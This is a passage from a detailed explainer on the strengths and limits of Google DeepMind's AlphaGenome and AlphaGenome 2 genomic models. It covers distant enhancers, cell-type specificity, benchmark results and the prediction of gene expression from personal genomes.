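AlphaGenome's input is more than five times as long as Enformer's, which gives it access to enhancers that Enformer could not take into account. It is also trained to predict contact maps, which addresses one of the two suspected weaknesses. But a longer input does not make the real enhancers easier to identify, because most of the added DNA is far from any given gene, where nearly all the candidates are false.

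Reports on AlphaGenome suggest that the problem remains. Mansour, the haematologist behind the TAL1 work, told The New York Times that the model's predictive power fades with distance from a gene. This is one experienced user's judgement, but it agrees with Google DeepMind's own statement. According to Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGenome: a framework for integrated regulatory variant interpretation*, the *Nature* paper also notes that performance may decline gradually with distance. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) compared predicted and measured effects for 15 regulatory elements and found that the predicted effects shrank faster with distance.

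It is harder to say how much AlphaGenome improved on Enformer at long range. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) lists the need for rigorous evaluation against experiments on distant elements among the model's important limitations. General benchmarks for genomic models may not fill this gap. *GENEB* (2026), for example, leaves out eQTLs more than 100,000 letters from their genes because most of the models it compares accept fewer than 6,000 letters.

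When a mutation is 300,000 letters from a gene, a low expression score from AlphaGenome is weak evidence that the mutation is harmless. The accessibility score, which does not depend on the distance to the gene, may be more informative. It can suggest that the mutation damages an enhancer, but researchers will need other evidence to identify which gene the enhancer controls.

### Enhancer–gene linking in AlphaGenome 2

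Enhancer–gene linking means predicting which enhancers act on which genes in a given cell type. Researchers can test these predictions against CRISPR experiments that silence possible enhancers and measure the expression of nearby genes. The dataset assembled for *ENCODE-rE2G* contains 10,411 element–gene pairs from such experiments. A good method ranks the pairs with a measured effect above the others.

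Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 achieves state-of-the-art results in linking enhancers to genes. On distant enhancers, it outperformed the first AlphaGenome, even after the researchers had fine-tuned that model (trained it further) on the relevant data. It also outperformed specialised models trained on single-cell measurements. The researchers used AlphaGenome 2 to produce an atlas of predicted enhancer–gene links across hundreds of human cell types.

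AlphaGenome 2 has the same one-million-letter input as the first version, so the improvement cannot come from a longer input. Its developers credit additional training data and a design change. Users now specify a tissue or cell type, which affects the calculation from the earliest layers. The result fits the explanation proposed for Enformer's errors. A model that better predicts which enhancers are active in a T cell, for example, can discard many of the false candidates around a gene.

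Better linking does not necessarily mean that the predicted effects are now the right size. In the 2023 tests, Enformer ranked confirmed enhancer–gene pairs above others reasonably well but greatly underestimated their effects. The group had to count any predicted change above about 3% as a link to recover half of the confirmed enhancers. A model that predicts 3% for every real enhancer and 1% for every false candidate ranks them perfectly, but it still greatly underestimates an enhancer that changes expression by 20%.

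The word "distal" is also ambiguous, because biologists use it both for enhancers only tens of thousands of letters from a gene and for much more remote ones. Most known links span less than 100,000 letters, so a model could score well overall and still do poorly beyond that distance. AlphaGenome 2 is clearly better at linking enhancers to genes, but showing that it has overcome the limit stated for the first version would require separate results comparing predicted and measured effects for links of more than 100,000 letters.

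More CRISPR interference experiments could supply those measurements, and Nagai and colleagues also see such experiments as a source of training data. The experiments can silence whole enhancers in their natural positions, alone or in combination, so they suit the study of distant regulation. But detailed experiments cover few places in the genome, so if developers add the results to a model's ordinary training data, the heavily studied regions can dominate. If developers instead train an existing model further on one region, its predictions may improve there but get worse for the rest of the genome.

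## Differences between tissues and cell types

A variant can change a gene's activity in one cell type but not in another. Avsec and Latysheva made better prediction of "cell- and tissue-specific patterns" a priority for future work. When the *Nature* paper appeared, Kristian Helin, chief executive of The Institute of Cancer Research in London, told the Science Media Centre that AlphaGenome performs well on overall gene expression, but that regulation specific to cell types "remains an important challenge".

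### Why the average effect is easier to predict

A variant that creates or destroys a transcription factor's binding site matters only in cells that make that factor and in which the DNA around the site is accessible. For instance, the leukaemia mutations near TAL1 create a site for MYB, so the same insertions would probably have little effect in a cell without MYB. Other sites bind transcription factors that nearly all cells make, and a variant that destroys one of those sites can have much the same effect everywhere.

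A variant's effect in one cell type therefore has a shared part and a specific part:

effect in a cell type = average effect across cell types + deviation in that cell type

Suppose a variant lowers an enhancer's activity by 1.0 in liver cells and by 0.8 in blood cells, on a logarithmic scale. The average effect is −0.9, and the difference between the cell types is 0.2. A model that predicts −0.9 for both gets the average right but misses the difference. If most variants are like this one, a model can remove most of its training error by learning the shared effect, and learning the difference between cell types reduces the error only slightly more.

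Measurement error adds to the problem. If each of the two measurements has a typical random error of 0.1, the error is about 0.07 in their average and about 0.14 in their difference. In this example, the difference is less than a quarter as large as the average effect, but its error is twice the error in the average. This makes differences harder to learn and lowers the best score any model could get against the measurements.

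### How whole tissue hides its cell types

All of the first AlphaGenome's training data came from bulk assays, which measure the combined signal from many cells. When the cells are all of one type, as in the track for natural killer cells, the result still describes that type. But a piece of liver or skin also contains blood vessels, connective tissue and immune cells, and a bulk assay merges their signals into one.

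For example, immune cells might make up 5% of a tissue sample. If a gene is equally active in every cell and a variant halves its expression only in the immune cells, expression in the whole sample falls by just 2.5%. On AlphaGenome's expression scale, the effect is about −0.69 in the immune cells and about −0.025 in the tissue. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If a variant raises expression by 20% in half of the cells and lowers it by 20% in the other half, the bulk measurement does not change.

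The mix of cell types in a tissue can also create differences between tissues that exist in no single cell type. If one tissue contains more immune cells than another, genes typical of immune cells will appear more active there, even if each immune cell makes the same amount of RNA in both tissues. A model trained on the two tissues can predict these measurements correctly without learning how any particular cell type controls those genes.

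Laboratory cell lines are much more uniform than tissue, but many come from tumours and have adapted to growing in culture. Gayoso and colleagues write that the first AlphaGenome relies mostly on data from bulk tissues and cell lines, and that it has difficulty distinguishing closely related cell types.

### Tests on two cell lines and 51 tissues

*BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) separated average effects from differences between cells. The benchmark, developed mainly at the University of Copenhagen, compares models that predict the effects of DNA changes. One of its tests uses 128 regulatory elements in which another group changed single letters and measured the results in two cell lines, HepG2 from a liver cancer and K562 from a leukaemia.

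The researchers correlated AlphaGenome's predictions with the measurements within each element and averaged the results. The average correlation was 0.532 for a mutation's mean effect across the two cell lines and 0.398 for the difference in its effect between them. AlphaGenome had not been trained on these measurements. When the researchers fitted a simple additional layer to part of the data, using the model's internal representation of each sequence, the correlation for differences rose only to 0.402.

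Other models did worse on differences. Enformer reached 0.282, and the best version of NTv3, a newer model, reached 0.256, although it was close to AlphaGenome on mean effects, at 0.492. AlphaGenome therefore predicts some cell-specific effects, and does so better than its competitors. Part of its remaining shortfall probably comes from the experiment, since Bjerregaard and colleagues caution that models tend to score lower on tasks where repeated measurements agree less well. However, liver cancer cells and leukaemia cells are very different from each other. Two kinds of T cell would share many more of their transcription factors, leaving smaller differences to predict.

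The benchmark also covers whole tissues, using GTEx data on 5,782 genes in 51 tissues. For each gene, the researchers paired every tissue with the one in which the gene's measured expression differed most. AlphaGenome's predicted differences had a correlation of 0.775 with the measured ones. This is a fairly easy version of the task, because it tests only the largest contrasts.

A harder test used the predicted expression of all the genes together to identify the tissue each profile belonged to. AlphaGenome's profiles matched the right tissue in 35 of 51 cases (68.6%), compared with 31.4% for Enformer and 2% for guessing. When the researchers used real measurements from half of the donors to identify tissues in the other half, they were right 99% of the time, so the tissues do have distinct profiles, which AlphaGenome's predictions only partly capture. The result is somewhat disappointing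 because GTEx was one of the model's main sources of training data.

These tissue tests concern the expression of genes in the reference sequence. They don't show whether the model can predict that a variant will have a stronger effect in one tissue than in another. A model could correctly predict that a gene is more active in liver than in muscle and still be wrong about which DNA letters are responsible.

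### Choosing changes that affect only one cell type

Researchers who design DNA for a therapy often want to raise a gene's activity in one cell type and leave it alone elsewhere. Bjerregaard and colleagues tested this with the same two cell lines. For each stretch of DNA, a model could choose one single-letter change or none, and the choice earned a score:

score = increase in the target cell line − size of the change in the other cell line

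A change that raised activity by 1.0 in liver cells and by 0.7 in leukaemia cells would score 0.3. AlphaGenome's choices scored 0.384 on average, compared with zero for making no change. A control that picked changes with similar predicted effects in the target line, without regard to the other line, scored only 0.086 lower. Less than a quarter of AlphaGenome's success therefore came from finding selective changes, and the rest came from finding changes with strong effects.

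The researchers selected changes using one set of laboratory measurements and checked them with another. These changes scored 0.603 higher on average than AlphaGenome's on the same data, which shows that much better choices were available.

A further task was to select enhancers that are active in two or three cell types and inactive in the other nine or ten. The score was the activity in the weakest wanted cell type minus any activity above background in the strongest unwanted one. Even with an extra layer fitted to similar data, selections based on AlphaGenome's output tracks averaged −0.222. In a typical selection, at least one unwanted cell type was therefore more active than one of the wanted ones. Enformer did almost as well, at −0.228, so AlphaGenome's longer input and finer detail gave it practically no advantage on these short sequences.

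### Variants in human neurons

Neurons are a harder case because they are difficult to obtain from living people and public catalogues cover their many types poorly. In *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) grew excitatory neurons from human stem cells and tested naturally occurring variants in them. They used a reporter assay, placing each piece of DNA next to a test gene and measuring that gene's RNA to see how active the piece was. The pieces were 270 letters long and came from possible regulatory elements near more than 500 genes, many linked to autism, schizophrenia or heart disease.

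The team obtained usable measurements for 38,968 variants, of which 1,018 (2.6%) had a statistically significant effect. They then tested how well several models distinguished these variants from the rest. One measure was the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen variant with an effect a higher score than a randomly chosen variant without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. AlphaGenome and Enformer both reached only about 0.57 to 0.58.

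The second measure combines precision, the share of flagged variants that have an effect, and recall, the share of variants with an effect that the model flags. A model that flags more variants usually gains recall and loses precision, so the researchers summarised precision over the whole range of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.026, the share of variants with an effect. AlphaGenome scored about 0.034. A smaller model called chromBPNet, trained only on DNA accessibility in the same type of neuron, scored 0.064.

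AlphaGenome did better in the most active regulatory elements, where the first measure rose to about 0.72. The researchers also trained a new model on the assay's own results, using AlphaGenome's fixed internal description of the DNA as a starting point. This model performed much better, reaching 0.78 on the first measure and 0.27 on the second for variants held back from its training. AlphaGenome had evidently learned patterns relevant to these variants, even though its ordinary scores reflected them poorly.

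Salomon and colleagues averaged each variant's predicted changes across all of the model's cell types and 11 kinds of output, so the low scores don't directly measure how well AlphaGenome predicts effects in neurons. A variant with a strong predicted effect in neurons and none elsewhere would have a small average. Scores from the closest neuronal tracks alone might have been better.

The researchers point out that the comparison also mixes two possible causes. The retrained model had data from the right cell type and the right kind of assay, while AlphaGenome had been trained on many cell types and on other assays. Short pieces of DNA in a reporter lack their usual surroundings, so even perfect predictions for the natural genome would not match this assay exactly. The result for chromBPNet is more suggestive of a cell-type effect, because that model had not trained on reporter data either,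 but it differs from AlphaGenome in other ways. The study is good evidence that AlphaGenome's all-purpose average is a weak guide to variant effects in neurons, but it doesn't establish how much of the weakness is due to cell type.

The catalogues are incomplete. In the same experiment, their annotations specific to excitatory neurons covered fewer than 3% of the elements that were significantly more or less active than scrambled DNA. Salomon and colleagues think missing neuronal data partly explains the low coverage. Some of the other elements may be normally closed in neurons and have worked only because the assay removed them from their packaging.

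### How AlphaGenome 2 uses the cell type

The first AlphaGenome does not take the cell type as an input. Its single internal representation of the DNA must therefore contain everything that distinguishes a T cell from a neuron before the final layers convert it into tracks.

AlphaGenome 2 takes a second input, which its developers call a condition: a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state, such as an immune cell's response to an infection. The model represents the condition as a list of numbers that adjust the calculation in successive layers, starting with the earliest. In the usual form of this technique, each layer multiplies its internal values by one set of numbers and adds another, both of which depend on the condition. The model can then give a detector for a transcription factor's binding site much more weight in cell types where the factor is active than in those where it is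 not.

Gayoso and colleagues also changed the training data. Single-cell sequencing measures RNA or DNA accessibility in individual cells, so researchers can sort the cells by type after the experiment, even if they came from one piece of tissue. Because the data for each cell are sparse, the team pooled cells of the same type into combined tracks, which resemble bulk data but don't mix cell types. The team added 3,977 of these tracks from 36 human and mouse studies to the bulk data, along with measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA itself, for 185 human tissues and cell types.

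After eight versions of the model had learned to predict tracks for these reference conditions, the developers refined them by freezing most of each model and adjusting only both the numbers that represent the conditions and the layers that use those numbers. This concentrated the training on differences between cells. The developers then combined the eight models into one.

In the last stage, they connected that model to a separate network trained on more than 100 million human single-cell RNA profiles. A user can supply RNA measurements from up to 256 cells, which the network converts into an input representing their state. The model then makes predictions for that state, so researchers can apply AlphaGenome 2 to cell types that aren't on its reference list. JBrowse's developers had to use a substitute cell type in the TAL1 example because they were limited to a fixed catalogue.

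Google DeepMind warns that AlphaGenome may fail if the user's cells differ substantially from the training data. It also labels each track by the evidence supporting it. Some tracks correspond to real measurements in that cell type. For others, the model fills in the results of a missing experiment from a different kind of measurement in the same cells. The remaining tracks have no benchmark, and the documentation advises users to treat those predictions as hypotheses.

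Other groups had previously tried single-cell training and conditioning separately. According to Gayoso and colleagues, neither alone had been shown to substantially improve predictions of variant effects over models like the first AlphaGenome. They attribute their own gains to combining early conditioning with more data.

### The TenK10K test

Google DeepMind's researchers tested the new model on TenK10K, a large study that links people's genetic variants to gene expression in individual immune cells. It covers 28 types of primary immune cell, meaning cells taken directly from people. The model had to distinguish causal variants, which themselves change a gene's expression, from variants that people merely tend to inherit with them.

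Recall at 90% precision rose from 16% with the first AlphaGenome to 30% with AlphaGenome 2, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026) and the developers' preprint, which calls the gain a doubling. The older model had received extra training on single-cell data for the comparison, so the improvement over the version released in January is probably larger.

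In a set with 1,000 causal variants, these percentages mean that AlphaGenome 2 would correctly flag 300 and raise about 33 false alarms. The older model would correctly flag 160 and raise about 18 false alarms. The other 700 causal variants would score too low for AlphaGenome 2 to flag at this threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but a larger share of the flagged variants would be false alarms. A variant that scores too low to be flagged could therefore easily be causal.

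Some of the missing 70% may not be causal, since TenK10K may have mislabelled a few non-causal variants that lie near the causal ones. The 90% precision applies only to the ratio of non-causal to causal variants in the test. With ten times as many non-causal variants for each causal one, the same threshold would produce about 333 false positives alongside the 300 correct results, and precision would fall to roughly 47%.

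Newzroom dot Africa also gives figures for the direction of a variant's effect on a gene, which rose from 23% to 43%. These presumably count only the effects that the model identified with high confidence, as the recall figures do, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that the model did worse than chance.

Google DeepMind developed both models and ran this comparison. The gain is large, even against a strong version of the older model, but it does not show how well AlphaGenome 2 predicts differences between cell types. A model could find more causal variants in immune cells by getting better at predicting effects that all immune cells share. To test for this, researchers could split the TenK10K results into a mean and a difference, as Bjerregaard and colleagues did for the two cell lines, and compare closely related cell types.

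In an example from inflammatory bowel disease, the developers showed that AlphaGenome 2 identified a variant that raises the activity of the gene ETS2 in gut macrophages, a type of immune cell. Like the TAL1 result, this reproduced a finding that other scientists had already published.

Immune cells are also among the easiest human cells to study, because a blood sample contains many types of them. Gayoso and colleagues note that single-cell studies linking variants to gene expression are still largely confined to a few accessible tissues. Predictions for individual cell types would be especially useful in the brain and other organs that are hard to sample, but researchers have far fewer measurements there to check them against.

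## Personal genomes

Even within one cell type, a gene's activity differs from person to person, partly because people's DNA differs. In June 2025, Google DeepMind stated that it had not designed or validated AlphaGenome to predict these differences from a person's DNA sequence. In later tests by other scientists, the model did clearly better than Enformer at this task, but on average it did worse than simple statistical models trained separately for each gene.

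### Variants, people and patients

Variant scoring compares two versions of the reference genome that differ at one place. All the scores in AlphaGenome Atlas are of this kind.

Personal genome prediction uses all the variants a person carries near a gene. People have two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and the set of variants on one copy is a haplotype. Researchers insert the variants of one haplotype into the reference sequence and run the model, then do the same for the other haplotype and average the two predictions. They check the result against RNA measured in cells from the same person.

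A variant can change a gene's expression without harming anyone, so even a perfect prediction of a person's RNA levels would not be enough to assess their health or diagnose a disease. *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* (2026) describes AlphaGenome as a predictor of functional effects, not a classifier of harmful variants.

Katherine Pollard, a data scientist at Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, called AlphaGenome state of the art but told The New York Times that it was a long way from a tool doctors could use to scan patients' genomes. AlphaGenome predicts the effect of a single mutation on one standard genome, whereas any two people's genomes differ at millions of places. Pollard said that assessing all those differences together is "a much, much harder problem".

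AlphaGenome accepts a sequence containing a person's variants, but good scores for single variants do not guarantee a good prediction for the whole sequence. Schilder, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects*, estimate that a personal genome differs from the reference at roughly 4 to 5 million places. That is about 1,500 differences in the longest sequence the model accepts. If the model made an independent error of 0.2% on each, the errors would typically add up to about 8%, enough to hide a real variant that changes expression by 5%.

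### Why a model can rank genes but not people

A gene's expression in one person has two parts:

expression in a person = gene's average across people + that person's deviation

On average, some genes make thousands of times as much RNA as others. Nearby variants usually cause much smaller deviations from a gene's average. AlphaGenome was trained on reference sequences, which contain no examples of these deviations. A model that predicts the averages can rank genes well by expression even if it gets every deviation wrong.

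Researchers calculate two correlations between predicted and measured gene expression. The correlation across genes uses many genes in one person. The correlation across people uses one gene in many people, and only this one tests personal genome prediction.

The table shows an invented gene with two nearby variants. Each copy of the common variant raises expression by 10 units, and each copy of the rarer variant raises it by 4. The model predicts the rarer variant's effect exactly but gets the sign of the common variant's effect wrong, predicting a drop of 5 units per copy.

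| Person | Copies of common variant | Copies of rarer variant | Real expression | Predicted expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 104 | 104 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 110 | 95 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 114 | 99 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 120 | 90 |

The predictions are exactly right for A and B, but the correlation across all five people is −0.79. Person E has the highest real expression and the lowest predicted expression. If the model had predicted a rise of 5 units per copy instead of a drop, the correlation would be 0.96, even though the predicted effect would still be half the real one.

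The wrong sign would hardly affect a ranking of genes by expression. If a second gene has an expression level of about 10 and a third about 1,000, the model still ranks this gene between them in all five people.

Common variants matter so much here because many people differ at them. If a variant occurs on a share f of all chromosomes, and people inherit their two copies independently, its contribution is:

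contribution to variance between people = 2 × f × (1 − f) × (effect per copy)²

By this formula, a variant on half of all chromosomes contributes about 25 times as much variance as an equally strong variant on 1% of them. Predicting the wrong direction of effect for one common variant can therefore outweigh correct predictions for many rare ones.

### The 2023 tests of older models

Wrong signs were a widespread problem in models before AlphaGenome. Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, tested Enformer and three other models on data from Geuvadis, a project that measured RNA in cell lines grown from people's blood. The test covered 421 people and 3,259 genes, each gene with at least one known eQTL.

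Enformer's correlation across genes averaged 0.55. Across people, the average for all four models was close to zero. Some genes had strong correlations, either positive or negative, so the models had not missed all the relevant variants. For the gene SNHG5, three of the models had strongly negative correlations and the fourth had a positive one. Overall, the models' correlations for a gene were more alike in strength than in direction. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models had probably identified many of the variants responsible but mispredicted whether they raised or lowered expression.

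Genes with strong eQTLs tended to have correlations of larger magnitude, but these were no more likely to be positive. Genes whose main eQTL was near the start of the gene also often had strongly negative correlations, so the wrong signs are at least partly a separate problem from the models' weakness on distant enhancers.

The researchers needed to know how much of the variation between people nearby DNA could explain at all. For this they used a linear model in the style of an established method called PrediXcan:

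predicted expression = baseline + weight 1 × copies of variant 1 + weight 2 × copies of variant 2 + …

Researchers fit the weights to DNA and RNA measurements from the same people, usually with elastic net, which keeps the weights small and sets many to zero. Each gene needs its own model, and a variant missing from the training data has no weight. This simple approach explained much more of the variation between people than any of the deep-learning models, even when it used only variants within Enformer's input range.

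Sasse and colleagues published a similar study in the same journal issue. Cai and colleagues summarise both studies as showing that Enformer predicts regulatory signals along the genome well, but explains differences in gene expression between people poorly and often gets the direction of those differences wrong.

### AlphaGenome on GTEx donors

Shen (2025) reported the first detailed test of how well AlphaGenome predicts gene expression from personal genomes, in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*. The test covered 300 genes and used DNA and RNA from 953 GTEx donors. To choose the genes, Shen fitted an elastic net to each candidate, sorted the candidates into ten groups by how well the elastic net predicted their expression, and drew 30 at random from each group. The sample therefore ranges from genes on which the elastic net had no success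 to genes for which it explained more than half of the variation in expression.

AlphaGenome has tracks for GTEx tissues, so Shen used its predictions directly. Enformer has none, so Shen added a simple layer that converts the model's internal representation of the DNA into average expression for each tissue. Neither model had been trained on the donors' individual sequences.

AlphaGenome's correlation across people was positive for 2,459 combinations of gene and tissue and negative for 971. For Enformer, 1,557 were positive and 1,873 negative. AlphaGenome therefore got the direction right in about 72% of cases and Enformer in about 45%, slightly worse than chance. Shen expresses the improvement as an odds ratio of 3.0:

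odds ratio = (2,459 / 971) / (1,557 / 1,873) ≈ 3.0

The odds of a positive correlation were about 2.5 to 1 for AlphaGenome, compared with 0.83 to 1 for Enformer. AlphaGenome's odds were therefore about three times as high, but this does not mean that it was right three times as often.

In this count, a correlation of 0.01 is a success. The count includes genes for which the donors' DNA may hold very little information about expression, and on those even an excellent model would be right only about half the time. Results for different tissues are also not independent, because a variant given the wrong sign in lung will probably have the wrong sign in skin too. The gain is more modest when the size of the correlation is considered, with a median 0.07 higher than Enformer's.

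The change was large for some genes. In lung, the correlation for CUTALP went from −0.81 with Enformer to 0.82 with AlphaGenome. Enformer's predictions for this gene had been almost as strongly correlated with the measurements as AlphaGenome's, but in the opposite direction.

Elastic net did better than AlphaGenome overall. AlphaGenome was significantly better in only 218 combinations of gene and tissue, about 6% of the total. Shen also tried random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent interactions between variants. AlphaGenome was significantly better than random forest in 63 combinations. Both methods had an advantage over AlphaGenome because they had trained on other GTEx donors and could learn each variant's effect from them. Their results still show that the DNA contains predictive information that AlphaGenome does not use correctly.

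For a few genes, AlphaGenome may have captured a pattern that a linear model cannot represent. For ABI3 in cultured fibroblasts, a type of cell found in skin, AlphaGenome and random forest both reached correlations of about 0.45, while elastic net's was slightly negative. Both successful methods gave the greatest weight to the same single-letter change and separated people with high expression from those with low expression. But within each of those groups, the two sets of predictions were almost unrelated. Shen chose ABI3 because it was the strongest case among genes on which random forest had already beaten elastic net, so the result is weak evidence about typical genes.

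### AlphaGenome on blood-derived cell lines

In *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, Li, Luo and Huang (2026) used Geuvadis data from 100 people to compare AlphaGenome's predictions with those of Enformer, Borzoi and several models that learn from DNA sequences alone. Among the models not trained on individual genomes, AlphaGenome had the highest correlations across people, but they were modest.

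The group repeatedly shuffled the measured values among the 100 people to identify correlations that were unlikely to be due to chance. AlphaGenome's predictions passed this test for 64 of 200 genes. About 20 would be expected to pass by chance at the lenient threshold used, so the model had real skill on a minority of genes. For some others, its predictions were still negatively correlated with the measured values. The correlation for HLA-DQA1, an immune gene, was −0.153, compared with −0.257 for Enformer.

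The same study tested whether the problem begins before the step from DNA accessibility to RNA. Across people, AlphaGenome's predicted accessibility had an average correlation of only 0.168 with measured accessibility. The model already has difficulty predicting whose DNA is more open around a gene, though accessibility is one of its standard outputs.

*Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* (2025) had already reported that AlphaGenome and similar models could not predict differences between people in the expression of genes held back from training. It used a framework called gLM2X-Tower. The study's design and wording are so close to those of the xDecoder paper that it is probably an earlier version of the same work and should not count as separate confirmation.

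Shen agrees with Li and colleagues that AlphaGenome is the best of the reference-trained models they compared but falls short of linear models fitted to each gene. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Shen stressing the improvement over Enformer in predicting direction and Li and colleagues stressing how weak the correlations still are. Their numbers are not directly comparable. Shen averaged predicted RNA along whole genes in many tissues and deliberately included genes that are hard to predict. Li and colleagues used the predicted signal where RNA copying begins, in one cell type, and only for genes with known eQTLs. They also left out inserted and deleted letters.

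According to Cai and colleagues, a 2026 preprint by Tu and colleagues found the same gap between people for AlphaGenome and Borzoi that earlier work had found for Enformer.

Shen and the Hong Kong group both tested AlphaGenome before Google DeepMind released it for download, so neither trained it on individual genomes. Their results apply to the model as supplied and don't show how it might perform after further training on people's DNA and RNA.

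### Training on people's own DNA and RNA

A natural remedy is to train a model on many people's sequences and their measured expression. Spiro, Tu and colleagues built the software SAGE-net ("small and good enough") for this purpose and described it in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (2026). It trains compact models that run much faster than Enformer, so researchers can repeat experiments many times.

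For each gene and person, the model receives three sequences of 40,000 letters: the reference and the person's two haplotypes. It predicts the gene's average expression from the reference, then compares the haplotypes with the reference to predict how far the person's expression is from that average. The training error combines the errors in both predictions, with an adjustable weight. Separating the two predictions makes the model learn about differences between people, which the much larger differences between genes would otherwise obscure.

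The team used brain tissue from 859 people and trained the model on 734 genes that PrediXcan predicts well. For those genes, the model did about as well as PrediXcan in people left out of training, including 205 GTEx donors. But it could not predict differences between people for genes left out of training. Changes to the model's design, input length and training error did not solve the problem.

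A model can memorise that a certain letter at a certain place near a gene it has already seen goes with higher expression. This works in new people because most people share the same common variants around a gene. The letter need not cause the higher expression, as long as people usually inherit it together with the variant that does. But at another gene the variants and the surrounding sequence are different, so the memorised link is useless. To predict expression there, the model would need a general rule, such as how a change in a particular binding site affects a gene.

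Several of the team's results point to memorisation. Variants found on fewer than 5% of chromosomes contributed little to the predictions. Accuracy on the original genes fell when the researchers added more genes to the training, even though more genes should have made a general rule easier to learn. With each pass through the training data, the model also got worse at predicting the average expression of genes it had not seen.

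Li and colleagues also trained one of their models on between 50 and 250 people. As the number of people increased, the model's accuracy rose steadily on genes it had seen in training, but on new genes the correlation across people stayed close to zero. Additional people mostly supply more copies of the same common variants rather than new examples of how regulatory DNA works.

Other groups have found the same pattern with larger models. In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) trained Enformer further on blood samples from 670 GTEx donors. Its predictions improved for new people but not for new genes. Pollard also explained AlphaGenome's limit to The New York Times. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) also tried further training on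 people's DNA and RNA. Li and colleagues cite this work as another case in which the gains did not carry over.

Memorisation is probably not the full explanation. For the gene GSTM3, a model trained only on the reference genome predicted differences between people in the wrong direction. After training on personal genomes, the model recognised a binding site for HLF, a transcription factor that lowers the gene's activity, and correctly predicted the effect of a variant that destroys the site. Such a rule could apply to other genes, but Spiro and colleagues did not find enough learning of this kind to improve predictions for unseen genes.

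Training on personal genomes worked better for DNA methylation than for gene expression. It improved predictions for regions the model had not seen, especially when the team increased the number of training regions to 100,000. Methylation is simpler to predict than RNA levels, which also depend on what happens to the RNA after the cell makes it. The result suggests that training on personal genomes can teach a model general rules if the data cover enough different regions. Researchers can't enlarge an expression dataset in the same way because humans have fewer than 100,000 protein-coding genes.

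Training on personal genomes may also improve the scoring of single variants. In *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025) matched laboratory measurements to the DNA of the people who had supplied the cells instead of to the reference genome. Their models predicted variant effects better and kept this improvement after further training on other types of cells and experiments.

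Another option is to give a model each person's measured DNA accessibility as well as the sequence, as Li and colleagues did. For unseen genes, this raised the average correlation across people from −0.003 to 0.129. But adding up the measured accessibility around each gene, without any model of the DNA, gave 0.140, so the improvement came from the measurement and not from a better interpretation of the sequence. This approach also requires a laboratory experiment on cells from every person, which removes much of the appeal of predicting from DNA.

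For people with well-studied common variants, a linear model is currently more accurate for many genes. Sequence models remain attractive because they can assess a variant that no one in the training data carried. In the Hong Kong study, PrediXcan found no useful common variants for 46 genes, so it gave everyone the same prediction, while the best xDecoder model still predicted some of the differences between people. Rare variants would be a stronger reason to use a sequence model, but the group says this needs direct testing.

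### The same variant on different haplotypes

A standard AlphaGenome score gives a variant one effect per track, the effect it has in the reference sequence. In a person, other variants nearby may change that effect. Schilder and colleagues examined how much this matters in the predictions of other models. They inserted about 85,000 variants, most of them from clinical databases, into sequences from 3,819 people around the world, and calculated:

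score on a haplotype = prediction with the variant − prediction for the same haplotype without it

Many variants had different scores on different haplotypes because they interacted with nearby variants. Some had scores typical of harmful changes on certain haplotypes and of harmless changes on others.

One example is a variant in BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. On most haplotypes, SpliceAI predicted that the variant would make the cell treat an AG in the wrong place as the end of an intron. Two haplotypes found only in South Asian people have a C in place of the A, so they lack this AG, and the predicted effect fell below the threshold for altered splicing.

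The study found similar differences in RNA levels predicted by Flashzoi, a faster version of Borzoi. For one variant near the gene CTNS and another near MLH1, the predicted effect varied more than tenfold between haplotypes. The score on the reference sequence was well below the average across people.

Schilder and colleagues did not test AlphaGenome, which came out after they had started their study. The same question applies to it, because its predictions also depend on the surrounding sequence. Researchers could insert a variant into a patient's own haplotype and score it there, but if the score changed, it would not necessarily be more accurate.

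Nobody has systematically measured the same variants on many human haplotypes, so it is uncertain why scores vary. Some of the variation may be real biology, as the BRCA1 example suggests, and some may come from models reacting to irrelevant changes in the surrounding letters. The latter is a serious possibility for predictions of gene expression, because such models often get the direction of an effect wrong. The evidence for splicing is better. SpliceAI's scores matched the results of a laboratory experiment on about 30,000 versions of a short BRCA2 sequence, including some effects that depended on two changes together.

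Averaging each variant's scores over all haplotypes made them agree better with existing information about the variants, such as how common they are and how well evolution has preserved the site. With Flashzoi, the average matched better than the reference score for 95.9% of the types of information compared. Averaging therefore seems useful, but this does not prove that the differences between haplotypes are real, because averaging over thousands of sequences would also cancel out random instability in a model.

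### Ancestry

Differences between haplotypes raise the question of whether AlphaGenome works equally well for people of different ancestry. The human reference genome comes mainly from one individual, and about 85% of GTEx donors have European ancestry. Sun and colleagues tested AlphaGenome and Borzoi on eQTLs from the blood of 224 African American, 209 Caribbean Hispanic and 235 non-Hispanic White participants in an Alzheimer's disease study. They scored one variant at a time, so the study did not test predictions from personal genomes.

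Both models did poorly on ordinary eQTLs in every group. Even for variants within 3,000 letters of a gene's start, they predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 50% to 55% of the time. These low scores are partly due to the test, because many eQTLs are not causal, and a model that correctly predicts no effect for such a variant will appear wrong.

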